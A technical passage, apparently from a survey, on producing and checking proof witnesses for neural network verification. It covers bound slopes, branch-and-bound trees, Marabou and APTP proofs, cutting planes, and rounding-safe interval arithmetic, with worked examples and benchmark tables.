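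Some producers use bounds that no single backward pass can reproduce. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) argues that going beyond α-CROWN requires treating each ReLU's on/off state as a binary variable. For some small networks, *Beta-CROWN* reports spending 80% of the time budget computing intermediate bounds with mixed-integer programming. A witness for such a bound needs its own tree of cases. If that tree takes too much computation, the producer can export a looser bound, as long as the final margin stays positive.

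### Why each bound needs its own slopes

The slopes that are best for the margin may be poor for a hidden neuron, and two hidden neurons may need different slopes at the same earlier neuron. Suppose the example had a second hidden layer with these two pre-activations:

- p = 1.5 + h1 − h2
- q = 1.55 + 0.5 h1 − h2

Both are always positive, with minimums of 0.5 and 0.05, but intervals give lower limits of −0.5 and −0.45. If neuron 1 has the lower line h1 ≥ αz1, the backward passes give

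p ≥ 1/6 − |α − 2/3| and q ≥ 0.5α − 0.45.

Proving that p is positive requires a slope between 1/2 and 5/6, and proving that q is positive requires a slope above 0.9, so no single slope proves both. If the margin's proof relies on both neurons being active, the witness must contain two slopes for neuron 1, such as 2/3 for the pass from p and 1 for the pass from q.

α-CROWN optimises the slopes behind l and u jointly with those in the final pass, and *Beta-CROWN* stresses that the two sets are independent variables. If a witness contained only the final slopes, the checker would have to reuse them for the earlier passes and could get much looser values of l and u. The final lines might then fail their tests.

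Joint optimisation makes the producer's search non-convex, but the checker can still process the result layer by layer.

*Beta-CROWN* shares slopes among all passes that start in the same layer to reduce the number of variables. Xu and colleagues had gone further, using one set of slopes for every intermediate bound and the final one. Sharing makes the witness smaller, but in the example the proof would fail because p and q are in the same layer.

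### The size of the problem for seven layers of 250 neurons

A network for classifying handwritten digits with 784 inputs, seven hidden layers of 250 neurons and 10 outputs has 784 × 250 + 6 × 250 × 250 + 250 × 10 = 573,500 weights. The backward pass for one margin uses each weight once, so it takes about 574,000 multiply-adds, not counting the small amount of computation for the lines themselves.

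Bounding the first hidden layer requires no backward pass. For later layers, the amount of computation depends on how many layers the pass must go back through. The number of slopes is largest when every neuron is unstable.

| Starting layer | Multiply-adds per pass | Slopes per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 196,000 | 250 |
| 3 | 258,500 | 500 |
| 4 | 321,000 | 750 |
| 5 | 383,500 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 446,000 | 1,250 |
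| 7 | 508,500 | 1,500 |
| Sum | 2,113,500 | 5,250 |

Each layer has 250 neurons, and each neuron needs one pass for its lower limit and one for its upper limit. Multiplying the sums by 500 gives about 1.06 billion multiply-adds and 2.6 million slopes. The intermediate bounds take about 1,800 times as much work as the final bound, and they have more than four times as many slopes as the network has weights.

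| How the checker gets l and u | Slopes in the witness | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | 1.1 million |
| Passes that stop two layers back | 0 with a fixed rule | 254 million |
| Full passes, fixed rule | 0 | 1.06 billion |
| Full passes, slopes shared within a starting layer | 10,500 | 1.06 billion |
| Full passes, separate slopes | 2.6 million | 1.06 billion |

The producer can shrink the last witness by rounding its slopes. In single precision, the 2.6 million slopes take 10.5 megabytes, compared with 2.3 megabytes for the weights. Each slope fits in one byte if it is rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/128, which reduces the total for the slopes to 2.6 megabytes. Rounding changes each slope by at most 1/256, and the rounded slopes are still valid. Before exporting l and u, the producer has to recompute them with the rounded slopes.

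The work is harder to reduce, so it matters how often the checker must repeat it. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) considers a verifier that updates its intermediate bounds after every split. In the worst case, each update takes two bound computations per neuron beyond the first hidden layer, or 3,000 per case in the network above. The earlier verifier BaBSR made this practical only by using loose methods and keeping the better result for each layer. The 2021 paper instead computes the bounds once, before any splitting, and reports that the time saved outweighs the looser bounds. *Beta-CROWN* reaches a similar conclusion for most models.

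The same choice helps a checker, because intermediate bounds that hold on the whole box also hold on every part of it. The checker can therefore verify them once and reuse them for all the leaves.

### Proving only the bounds that matter

Some uses of a neuron don't depend on its bounds l and u. The lower line h ≥ αz is valid for every z when α is between 0 and 1, so a pass doesn't need the bounds of a neuron that has a positive coefficient. In the margin 1.5 + h1 − h2, only neuron 2's bounds matter, and the result would still be valid if neuron 1's bounds were wrong.

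A neuron with a negative coefficient needs an upper line. If the producer marks the neuron as always active, the line is h ≤ z and the checker needs only a proof that l ≥ 0. If the producer marks it as always inactive, the checker needs only a proof that u ≤ 0. An unstable neuron usually needs both bounds, l and u.

These rules save the most work at the last hidden layer, because only the final pass uses that layer's bounds. If half of the layer's neurons have positive coefficients, the checker can skip half of the passes that start there. In the 250-neuron network, that saves about an eighth of the total work, because passes from the last hidden layer, layer 7, are the longest. The saving is smaller if the checker must verify nine margins, one for each rival class, because a neuron may have a positive coefficient in one margin and a negative one in another. In early layers, hundreds of passes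 go through each neuron, and most unstable neurons will need an upper line in at least one of them.

A producer can save more by using the slack in the final margin. In the original example, the proof still works if both upper limits rise from 2 to 2.3, because the bound on h1 + h2 becomes about 3.485 and f is still at least 0.015. The proof fails only when the limits reach 7/3. A producer can start with the tight bounds, replace some with interval bounds and keep each replacement that leaves the margin positive. After each change in an early layer, it must recompute the later bounds that depend on it. The final witness contains slopes only for the remaining tight bounds.

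### Removing unneeded bounds from Marabou's proofs

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* applies this idea to the derived limits, or lemmas, in Marabou's proofs. When the search closes a leaf, the method works backwards from the contradiction:

1. It lists the lemmas that supplied the limits used in the leaf's weighted sum.
2. For each listed lemma, it calculates how much the sum would rise if the original limit replaced the derived one.
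3. It removes lemmas from the list, starting with the smallest effect, for as long as the sum stays negative.
4. It repeats the process for the vector of each remaining lemma, which may depend on earlier lemmas. The slack is now the difference between the limit that the vector proves and the limit that the lemma claims.

Marabou numbers lemmas in the order it derives them, and the analysis considers only lemmas with lower numbers, which prevents circular proofs. Marabou can delete an unused lemma once it has explored the whole part of the search tree where that lemma applies.

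The third step of the printed algorithm has a small error. It allows the total rise to equal the slack, which would make the sum exactly 0, and 0 is not a contradiction. A correct checker would reject such a leaf, so the error can lose a proof but cannot make a false property pass.

Removing the smallest effects first leaves each vector with as few lemmas as possible, but this may not give the smallest proof overall. Suppose a vector has a slack of 1 and uses two lemmas with effects of 0.5 and 0.6, so only one can be removed. If another part of the proof uses the first lemma anyway, removing the second is better. The implementation therefore tries to remove only lemmas that the proof does not use elsewhere. A second version first tries to remove lemmas that depend on many others.

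The developers tested the methods on six benchmarks. The table compares the original system with the smallest-effect-first version, using averages over the queries that every version solved.

| Benchmark | Hidden neurons | Vectors per proof | Checking time | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66.4 → 7.8 s | +11% |
| Cersyve (control) | 65 to 198 | 163,592 → 51,284 | 13.8 → 2.6 s | +7% |
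| CORA (digit images) | 1,750 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 s | +24% |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 112 | 55,343 → 34,853 | 2.7 → 1.9 s | −2% |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.32 → 0.11 s | +5% |
| SafeNLP (text) | 128 | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 → 1.0 s | +2% |

Proof size fell by 37% to 82% and checking time by 29% to 88%. Most of the reduction in size comes from tracing dependencies, which alone removed 69% of the vectors on CORA. Adding the slack test raised this to 82%. The version that considers dependencies across the whole proof removed 76% on CORA but added only 10% to the verification time, so it may be the better choice when the producer's time matters more than proof size.

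Checking time did not fall in proportion to size. The developers suspect their method tends to keep vectors with few nonzero entries, which take less time to check.

The CORA network has the same seven layers of 250 neurons as the network in the size calculation above. Before minimisation, checking a proof took longer on average than verification (1,633 against 1,278 seconds). Minimisation reduced the proofs from about 28 vectors per hidden neuron to about 5. With a five-hour limit per query, it also raised the number of unsat results from 107 to 122 out of 189 queries, mainly because checking was faster.

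These measurements used Marabou's floating-point checker. Marabou's developers leave proofs for abstract interpretation methods such as DeepPoly to future work, because such proofs must also justify the linear relaxations. The savings would probably be smaller for CROWN-style witnesses. Marabou may derive new bounds for the same variable many times during a search, whereas a CROWN-style witness without splits needs at most two bounds per neuron, and in a fully connected network later passes use most of them.

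## Witnesses for branch-and-bound proofs

Branch and bound can prove that 3.2 − h1 − h2 is positive on the example network, although the relaxation over the whole box gives only about −0.13. Splitting on the signs of the two neurons gives three leaves:

| Leaf | Margin in this leaf | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | 3.2 − h2 | 1.2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 3.2 − z1 | 1.2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 3.2 − z1 − z2 = 2.2 − 2 x1 | 0.2 |

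The checker must verify that the leaves together cover every input, and that each leaf either has a valid positive bound or contains no inputs. Neither check is enough alone. If 3.2 is replaced with 2.9, the property is false, but the first two leaves still have valid bounds of 0.9. If the producer left out the third leaf, a checker that tested only the leaves it received would accept the false property.

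### Covering every case

Checking that neuron splits cover every input needs no arithmetic, because every input gives either z1 ≥ 0 or z1 ≤ 0. The safest witness format is the branching tree itself. Each branching point names a neuron and the checker generates both cases, so the producer cannot omit one.

Some formats list the leaves instead. Deciding whether an arbitrary list of sign patterns covers all combinations is coNP-complete, but a list that comes from a tree is easy to check. The checker finds a neuron that occurs in every pattern, divides the list by that neuron's sign, and repeats this on both parts until each part is a single pattern with no splits left. It rejects the proof if a part is empty or has no neuron that occurs in all its patterns.

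Gokavarapu's split rule in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* also requires the cases to be disjoint, but safety doesn't depend on this. An input with z1 = 0 can belong to both cases, which is convenient because linear programs cannot express the strict inequality z1 < 0. A gap between the cases would leave some inputs unchecked, so a producer must not replace z1 > 0 with z1 ≥ 10⁻⁶.

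Input splits divide the box itself. Splitting the example's box at x1 = 0 proves the same property with two leaves. When x1 ≥ 0, both neurons are always active and the margin is at least 0.2. When x1 ≤ 0, both pre-activations lie between −1 and 1 and the margin is at least 1.7.

Coverage here can depend on rounding. If the producer writes out a box for each leaf and rounds a shared boundary differently in two of them, the boxes can leave a gap that contains a counterexample. The tree should therefore store each boundary once and let the checker derive both halves from it. The boundary can be any number, even a badly rounded one, as long as both halves use it.

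A neuron split tightens the bound by replacing a relaxed ReLU with an exact linear function, while an input split does so mainly through new intermediate bounds. If the half with x1 ≥ 0 kept the original limits of −1 and 2, its bound would still be −0.13.

### One multiplier per split constraint

Fixing neuron 1 as inactive sets h1 to 0 and excludes every input with z1 > 0, but the plain backward pass uses only the first fact. For the margin 1.5 + h1 − h2, it gives −1/2 in the inactive case and −1/6 in the active case. The slopes 0 and 1 give the same bounds without any split, so the split does not improve them.

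*Beta-CROWN* adds a multiple of the split constraint to the linear bound:

- for a split z ≤ 0, it adds βz
- for a split z ≥ 0, it adds −βz

For any β ≥ 0, neither term can be positive inside the leaf, so the new expression is at most the old one there and is still a valid lower bound. The pass then minimises over the whole box as before, and the minimum can rise because the extra term is positive at inputs outside the leaf.

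In the inactive case of the example, the pass starts from 1.5 − h2 ≥ 5/6 − (2/3) z2. Adding βz1 and inserting the weights gives

1/2 + β/2 + (β − 2/3) x1 + (β/2 + 1/3) x2,

whose minimum over the box is 1/6 − |β − 2/3|. Any β between 1/2 and 5/6 proves the property. In the active case the bound is 1/6 − |β − 1/3| for β up to 5/3. A slope of 2/3 would have proved this particular margin without a split, but deeper networks often need both.

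*Beta-CROWN* derives the β term by Lagrangian relaxation and weak duality, and uses gradient ascent to search for good values of β and the slopes together. In the relaxed linear program, β is the dual multiplier of the split constraint. For each split, the checker's only extra work is to set β to 0 if it is negative and add one number to one coefficient.

Empty leaves need no special treatment. In the earlier empty case, with x1 ≥ 0.5 and z1 ≤ 0, the term βz1 is at least β/2 throughout the box, so a large enough β makes any bound positive.

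A leaf's witness therefore contains:

- its splits, which the checker can read from the tree
- one β for each split neuron in each backward pass that uses the split
- lines for the neurons that are still unstable
- slopes and β values for any intermediate bounds that this leaf tightens

In the network with seven layers of 250 neurons, the final pass of a leaf with 20 splits has at most 1,730 slopes and 20 values of β, which take about 7 kilobytes in single precision.

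### Which intermediate bounds a leaf may inherit

A leaf may use any intermediate bound proved for the whole problem or for a case that contains the leaf, but not one proved only for another branch.

Suppose z1 ≤ 0 in the example. Since z2 = z1 − x2, the upper limit of z2 falls from 2 to 1. A backward pass from z2 proves this with β = 1. The upper line for neuron 2 becomes h2 ≤ (1/2)(z2 + 1). With β = 1/2 in the final pass, the lower bound on 1.5 + h1 − h2 rises from 1/6 to 1/2, which is the exact minimum on this leaf. The limit of 1 does not hold in the other branch, because the input (1, −1) gives z1 = 1 and z2 = 2.

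A checker can enforce the rule by walking the tree depth-first, as Isac and colleagues' checker does for Marabou's proofs. It adds new bounds when it enters a case and discards them when it leaves.

Inheriting intermediate bounds saves most of the checking work when there are many leaves. For the 250-neuron network with 1,800 leaves, checking takes about 2.1 billion multiply-adds if all the leaves inherit one set of bounds, and about 900 times as many if the witness proves a separate set for each leaf.

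If both cases of a split have a proven lower bound on the same quantity, the smaller bound also holds for the parent. Gokavarapu makes this an explicit proof rule called Merge.

Some verifiers shrink the input box inside a leaf. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou et al., 2025) uses linear constraints to do this for both kinds of split and reports up to 96% fewer subproblems. In the example, z1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≥ −1 imply x1 ≤ 0. This new limit is another derived bound, valid only in this case and its subcases, and its witness is the multipliers 1 and 1/2.

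### Reusing contradictions in other branches

A leaf's proof often uses only some of its splits. In the opening table, the second leaf has the constraints z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, but its bound of 1.2 also holds without z1 ≥ 0, because h1 is never more than 2. So any counterexample, in any branch of the tree, must have neuron 2 active. A statement about signs like this is a conflict clause, and a verifier can use it to skip later cases.

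The three leaves give three clauses: neuron 1 is active, neuron 2 is active, and they are not both active. These cannot all be true, so there is no counterexample. The checker no longer needs a tree to show that the leaves cover every case, only a proof that the clauses are contradictory, which SAT solvers already produce.

The clause must include every split that the bound depends on, directly or indirectly. For example, if a leaf uses the limit z2 ≤ 1, which follows from z1 ≤ 0, its clause must include the split on neuron 1 even if the final pass has β = 0 for that split. Gokavarapu's guarded certificates record these dependencies by pairing a Farkas vector with the set of signs it depends on. If a verifier has also split the inputs, a clause learned in one part of the input box may be false in another.

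Picid (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines the verifier Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL. When Marabou closes a case, Picid traces the proof back to the splits it used and gives CaDiCaL a clause that rules out that combination of splits. CaDiCaL then produces a proof in the LRAT format that the closed cases cover every possibility. Picid merges this proof with Marabou's proofs of the individual cases into one file in Alethe, a standard proof format. Carcara, a separate program, checks the file in arbitrary-precision arithmetic.

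The table compares ordinary Marabou with Picid on one processor core. The times are averages over the unsat queries that every tested version solved.

| Benchmark | Queries | Unsat results | Verification time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 84 → 98 | 647 → 256 s | 566 → 173 s |
| Cersyve | 20 | 8 → 9 | 253 → 90 s | 272 → 80 s |
| SafeNLP | 1,080 | 204 → 249 | 115 → 19 s | 232 → 50 s |
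| MNIST, fully connected | 540 | 166 → 212 | 336 → 58 s | 37 → 9 s |

With 16 cores, verification was faster still, but the average ACAS Xu check time rose to 329 seconds. The developers suspect that checks took longer because the parallel workers do not share clauses and so prove similar facts separately.

Carcara finished checking 514 of the single-core proofs and found 510 valid, one invalid, and three with holes. A hole is a step that Picid marks as unproved when its own test of a Farkas vector fails. The paper reports that more than 99.9% of proofs were valid, but these counts give 99.2%. On one Cersyve query, Picid wrongly answered unsat. The holes in its proof marked the cases where the error could be, so a user who accepted proofs with holes would have missed it.

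### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that removes points from the relaxation. Ladner and colleagues list two methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, that supply cuts to α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026.

One useful cut for the example is h1 + h2 ≤ 1.5 x1 + 1.5. With multiplier 1, it gives 3.2 − h1 − h2 ≥ 1.7 − 1.5 x1 ≥ 0.2, so the property needs no split. If the producer wrote 1.2 as the constant term, the same calculation would give a lower bound of 0.5, which is false because the network reaches 0.2. The checker therefore needs a proof of the cut before it uses the multiplier.

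The difficulty of that proof depends on where the cut comes from:

- **A few neurons.** The checker can go through the sign combinations. If both neurons are active, the cut above says 2 x1 + 1 ≤ 1.5 x1 + 1.5, which is true because x1 ≤ 1. The other three combinations also follow from the box. With k neurons there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, so this suits only small k.
- **Rounding.** Let p1 and p2 be 1 if their neurons are active and 0 otherwise. If a weighted sum of known constraints gives p1 + p2 ≤ 1.5, then p1 + p2 ≤ 1, because the left side is a whole number. The witness is the list of weights.
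- **Closed cases.** BICCOS turns conflict clauses into inequalities. "Not both active" becomes p1 + p2 ≤ 1, and the witness for the closed case proves it. That witness must not use the cut itself.
- **An external integer programming solver.** GCP-CROWN can take cuts from a commercial solver, which normally exports no derivation. The producer has to find a new proof for each one, or drop it and split further.

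Cuts from closed cases hold for every counterexample but not for every input. At (1, 0) both neurons are active and the margin is 0.2, so this input violates p1 + p2 ≤ 1. Such a cut can help prove that no counterexample exists, but a bound derived from it is not a lower limit on the margin over the whole box.

### Activation pattern tree proofs

Exporting slopes, multipliers and proofs of cuts requires changes throughout a verifier. The activation pattern tree proof (APTP) format from *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, NeurIPS 2025) records only the splits. It lists the neuron signs that define each leaf and omits the weights, which the checker reads from the network file. A verifier needs only one extra step in its main loop, which appends the current pattern whenever a case closes. The developers added this step to α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

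The example in their paper has four hidden neurons and four leaves. One leaf requires only that neuron 4 be inactive, which covers 8 of the 16 sign patterns. The other three leaves divide the patterns where neuron 4 is active.

The checker, APTPchecker, works as follows:

1. It tests that the patterns form a proper tree, which establishes coverage.
2. It encodes the network and the negated property as a mixed-integer program, with a 0/1 variable for each unstable neuron.
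3. For each leaf, it adds the leaf's signs and asks the commercial solver Gurobi whether any solution exists.
4. It accepts the proof if Gurobi reports every leaf infeasible.

Since the encoding is exact, the checker does not depend on how the verifier closed a leaf, even if it used cuts or learned clauses. NeuralSAT, for example, prunes its search with conflict clauses (*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The tree only divides the work, so even a tree with no splits would be a valid proof of a true property, but Gurobi would have to do the whole verification.

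A leaf reduces to a simple linear program only if every neuron has a fixed sign. Most leaves still contain hundreds of unstable neurons, so the preprint's claim that every leaf reduces this way is incorrect. Gurobi runs its own branch and bound inside the leaves that contain unstable neurons.

Two optimisations reduce this work. Stabilisation tightens the bounds on neurons to find neurons with a fixed sign, which need no 0/1 variable. With pruning, when a leaf proves infeasible, the checker tests its parent and skips the leaf's sibling if the parent is infeasible too. Stabilisation alone raised the number of solved problems by 36%, pruning alone by 5%, and the two together by 46%.

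#### Results on 400 problems

The preprint tests 16 networks with up to 3,920 neurons and 1.7 million parameters, each with 25 true properties. A problem counts as solved if verification, proof generation and checking all finish within 1,000 seconds.

| Verifier and checker | Fully connected (200) | Convolutional (200) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT with APTPchecker | 186 | 177 | 363 |
| Marabou with its own checker | 69 | 1 | 70 |

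These totals compare verifiers as well as checkers, and much of the gap may come from Marabou's slower search. The conference slides contain a fairer test, in which both checkers process proofs from the 54 problems that Marabou verified. The slides list mean times of 4 seconds for Marabou's checker and 3 for APTPchecker, medians of 204 and 9, and maximums of 785 and 38. The mean and median labels must have been swapped, because a single check of 785 seconds raises the mean of 54 checks above 14 seconds. The median times were therefore similar, at 4 and 3 seconds, but APTPchecker was about 20 times faster on average because it took much less time on the hard problems.

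The two main verifiers divide the work differently:

| Verifier | Leaves, mean (median) | Unstable neurons per program, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 95 (36) | 601 (545) |
| α,β-CROWN | 230 (180) | 414 (179) |

APTPchecker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs, depending on the verifier and its settings. The benchmark leaves out ACAS Xu, whose networks have so few inputs that verifiers do not need neuron splits. It also leaves out residual networks, which the checker does not yet support.

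#### A small proof and a large trusted solver

APTPchecker has about 800 lines of Python, compared with roughly 20,000 lines for a leading verifier. But its trusted computing base also includes Gurobi, a large closed-source program that computes in floating point. If Gurobi wrongly reports a leaf infeasible, APTPchecker accepts a false property. Hoen and Gleixner's tests of SCIP found such errors, but only a few. The code that computes the neurons' bounds is also trusted.

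The developers checked their algorithm with CrossHair, a tool that explores the paths through a Python program. They cut the checker to about 100 lines without optimisations and replaced Gurobi's answer with a simple made-up condition. CrossHair confirmed the expected result on 58 paths before it timed out with an overall status of "unknown". This is some evidence that the loop over the leaves is right, but it doesn't test the part that decides whether a leaf is infeasible. The preprint suggests using several solvers to guard against errors in one, which would help unless they share a weakness, such as similar numerical tolerances.

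Isac, Refaeli and colleagues expect NeuralSAT with this format to outperform Picid, but describe its proofs as far less detailed. They could not run the comparison because of technical problems.

Leaving out the multipliers saves little space. An average α,β-CROWN proof with 230 leaves and 414 unstable neurons per leaf would need about 95,000 slopes for its final passes, or 0.4 megabytes in single precision. Intermediate bounds would add to this, but the leaves can share them. For networks of this size, exporting the multipliers seems well worth the space, since it removes Gurobi from the trusted computing base.

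APTP is still useful when a verifier can't export multipliers. A separate producer could read the tree, solve a linear relaxation for each leaf with Gurobi, and export the dual multipliers for a small checker to repair and test. If a leaf's relaxation were too loose, the producer would have to split that leaf further.

### Proofs through a smaller network

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes to shorten proofs by verifying a smaller, abstract network. One part of the proof shows that the property holds for the abstract network, and the other shows that the abstract network covers every output of the original.

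The abstraction comes from the verifier CORA, which removes neurons with similar bounds and replaces their combined effect on the next layer with an interval. In the paper's example, two hidden neurons output 0 and a third outputs between 0.09 and 0.11. Their weights to the output are 1, 1 and −5, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. The abstract network drops all three and adds this interval to the output's constant.

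A program can check the second part by comparing the remaining weights with the originals, verifying the bounds of the removed neurons and recomputing the interval. It does not need to repeat CORA's choice of neurons. Marabou can prove the first part if it represents the interval either as two inequalities or as an extra input with its own limits.

The paper's description of the Marabou encoding uses the wrong interval, from −0.05 to 0.45. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the two remaining neurons contribute 0.7 and the real output is 0.2, so the removed neurons contribute −0.5, which lies outside that interval. A property proved for this encoding might not hold for the original network, but a checker that recomputed the interval would catch the mistake.

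The proposed algorithm first tries to verify the abstract network without producing a proof. If it finds a counterexample that does not hold for the original network, it refines the abstraction and tries again. It generates the proof only after an unsat answer, which avoids the overhead of proof production in failed attempts.

Linear bounds can express the same abstraction by making a removed neuron's lower and upper lines both horizontal. The abstraction therefore proves nothing that a CROWN-style witness could not, but it can shorten Marabou's vectors and reduce the number of neurons to split. It works best for neurons with narrow ranges. In the example network, replacing h2 with its interval from 0 to 2 lowers the bound on 3.5 − h1 − h2 to −0.5. The developers expect smaller proofs but have not yet implemented the method or measured its effect.

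## Outward-rounded interval arithmetic in the checker

A checker that computes in floating point must ensure that rounding doesn't make a bound look better than it is. It can round every operation in the safe direction, or it can round normally and then subtract a proved limit on the total error. Both methods use the processor's floating-point arithmetic, which is usually much faster than computing with exact fractions.

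### Rounding every operation outward

IEEE 754, the standard that most processors follow, lets a program round a result down or up as well as to the nearest floating-point number. Interval arithmetic uses these directed modes to keep the exact value between two computed limits. For the intervals [a, b] and [c, d], the rules are:

- The sum runs from a + c, rounded down, to b + d, rounded up.
- The product runs from the smallest of ac, ad, bc and bd, rounded down, to the largest of them, rounded up.

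*Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (Puranik and Sahinidis, 2017) describes optimisation solvers that use outward-rounded interval arithmetic to avoid losing solutions to rounding. A neural network checker mostly multiplies intervals by weights of known sign, and each such multiplication takes only two products.

Subtraction needs care. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits, and both upper lines in the example network have s = t = 0.667. The exact bound on f is then 3.5 − 2t − 3s = 0.165.

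| Rounding | 2t | 3s | Bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| To nearest | 1.33 | 2.00 | 0.17 |
| Every operation down | 1.33 | 2.00 | 0.17 |
| Subtracted terms up, differences down | 1.34 | 2.01 | 0.15 |

The first two results are too high, and 0.17 is even above the relaxation's true minimum, 1/6. Rounding everything down fails because it makes the subtracted terms too small. *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic* (Rump, 1999) gives the same warning for expressions of the form a − ab. The checker can avoid the problem by attaching the minus sign to the coefficient before multiplying. Rounding (−2)(0.667) down gives −1.34, so the checker can add all the terms with a single rounding mode.

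In a deeper network, the coefficients of the backward pass are also rounded. The checker can store a lower and an upper limit for each one, or store one number and account for its rounding error as in the residual correction. If the witness contains the coefficients, rounding affects only the comparison between layers.

Outward rounding also makes it safe to update a sum instead of recomputing it. Borst and colleagues update limits on each constraint's value this way as the variables' bounds change. An ordinary solver must recompute such sums regularly to stop rounding errors from building up, but theirs never does, because its rounding errors can only loosen the limits.

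### One error bound for a whole dot product

The second method starts by bounding the error of a single operation. If the operation does not overflow or underflow, the computed result equals the exact result times 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most the unit roundoff u. With rounding to nearest, u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision and 2⁻⁵³ in double.

In a dot product of length n, each product aᵢbᵢ goes through one rounding when the computer forms it and at most n − 1 more during the additions. Its contribution to the result is therefore aᵢbᵢ times at most n factors of the form 1 + δ. If nu is less than 1, the product of these factors differs from 1 by at most nu/(1 − nu). Adding up the errors gives the standard bound, which Rump credits to Wilkinson:

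|computed value − exact value| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) · Σ|aᵢbᵢ|.

Suppose n is 1,000 and the sum of the |aᵢbᵢ| is also 1,000. In single precision, nu is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, so the error is at most about 0.06. In double precision, it is at most about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The checker computes the dot product and the sum of absolute values in ordinary rounding, then subtracts the error bound from the dot product. It must enlarge the error bound slightly to cover rounding in the sum of absolute values, the error-bound formula and the final subtraction.

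This method gives looser results than directed rounding. Rump compared the two on 1,000 random dot products at each of several lengths, with entries between −1 and 1. With directed rounding, the error bound averaged 20% of the formula's value for length 10, 1.2% for length 1,000 and 0.04% for length 1,000,000. The formula assumes that every rounding error is proportional to the sum of all the absolute values. When the terms have mixed signs, both the partial sums and the actual errors stay much smaller.

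### When rounding can swallow a margin

If the error bound is larger than the margin, the checker has to reject a witness that it would accept under exact arithmetic. For a dot product of length 1,000 and a margin of 0.01, this happens once the sum of absolute values exceeds about 170 in single precision or about 90 billion in double precision.

Depth makes the problem worse, because later layers can amplify an early error. If the first layer of the network with seven hidden layers contributes an error of 10⁻¹³ in double precision, and each of the seven later layers multiplies it by 10, the final error is 10⁻⁶, which is too small to matter for most margins. In single precision, an initial error of 6 × 10⁻⁵ would grow to 600. The factor of 10 is only illustrative, but the example shows why a checker should use double precision even if the network runs in single.

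Weights that cancel can make rounding errors matter even in double precision. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) added a constant of 10⁶ to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled its effect in the output layer. The real-valued network hardly changed, but the rounding errors in its single-precision outputs grew by about six orders of magnitude. If a checker were given a network changed in this way, with 1,000 neurons and output weights of size 1, the sum of absolute values would be 10⁹ and the error bound would be about 60,000 in single precision and 0.0001 in double. A sound checker would compute a looser bound and might reject the witness, while a checker that ignored its own rounding could accept a false property.

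Half precision is unsuitable for long sums. Its unit roundoff u is 2⁻¹¹, so nu reaches 1 when the sum's length n is 2,048, and the standard formula no longer gives a bound.

### Midpoint-radius matrix products

Computing interval bounds for a whole layer, or running the backward passes for all its neurons together, requires matrix products with intervals. A straightforward implementation selects the endpoints and changes the rounding mode in its innermost loop, which is very slow. Revol and Théveny (2013), in *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations*, put the slowdown from changing modes at 10 to 100 times on processors that store the mode in a global setting.

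Rump avoids this by storing each interval as a midpoint and a radius. Let R be a matrix of known numbers, and let M and D hold the midpoints and radii of an interval matrix. The method encloses their product as follows:

1. Compute R·M with all operations rounded down, and call the result C₁.
2. Compute R·M again with all operations rounded up, and call the result C₂.
3. Still rounding up, compute the new midpoint C = C₁ + (C₂ − C₁)/2.
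4. Compute the new radius (C − C₁) + |R|·D, also rounded up.

In the example network, both inputs have midpoint 0 and radius 1. Therefore z1 has midpoint 0.5 and radius 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so it ranges from −1 to 2, as before.

The whole calculation changes the rounding mode only twice. The rest consists of ordinary matrix products, so it can use BLAS, the standard interface for fast matrix libraries. Rump's timings on a parallel computer of the 1990s show the benefit for matrices with 1,000 rows and columns:

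| Method | Known × interval matrix | Interval × interval matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints, mode changes in the inner loop | 570.8 s | 613.6 s |
| Endpoints, improved loop order | 107.6 s | 581.8 s |
| Midpoint-radius, one processor | 12.3 s | 16.2 s |
| Midpoint-radius, four processors | 3.8 s | 4.8 s |

The method needs three ordinary matrix products if one matrix is known exactly and four if both contain intervals, so it should take roughly three to four times as long as a single ordinary product. *Numerical Computations and Computer Assisted Proofs of Periodic Orbits* (2016) uses a four-product version for matrices of about 5,000 by 5,000. Ozaki, Ogita and colleagues (2012) developed variants with one, two or three products.

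Midpoint-radius multiplication loses some tightness when both factors are intervals. For example, the interval from 0 to 2 has midpoint 1 and radius 1. Multiplying it by itself gives midpoint 1 and radius 3, or −2 to 4, although the true range is 0 to 4. The radius is 1.5 times too large, and Rump proves that this is the worst case for a single product or matrix product. *Efficient implementation of interval matrix multiplication* reduces the worst-case factor to 1.18 but requires nine ordinary matrix products.

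This loss hardly matters for the networks considered so far, because Rump's theorem gives a factor of exactly 1 when one operand is known exactly, as the weights are. It can matter in transformers, which multiply activations by each other. The loss can also accumulate over many multiplications. In one of Rump's tests, with products of up to 99 factors, the midpoint form's average radius was up to 1.82 times that of endpoint arithmetic. For very narrow intervals, the midpoint form was often tighter.

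### Hardware and compiler pitfalls

The proofs above assume that the machine performs the operations as written. Revol and Théveny list many cases where it doesn't.

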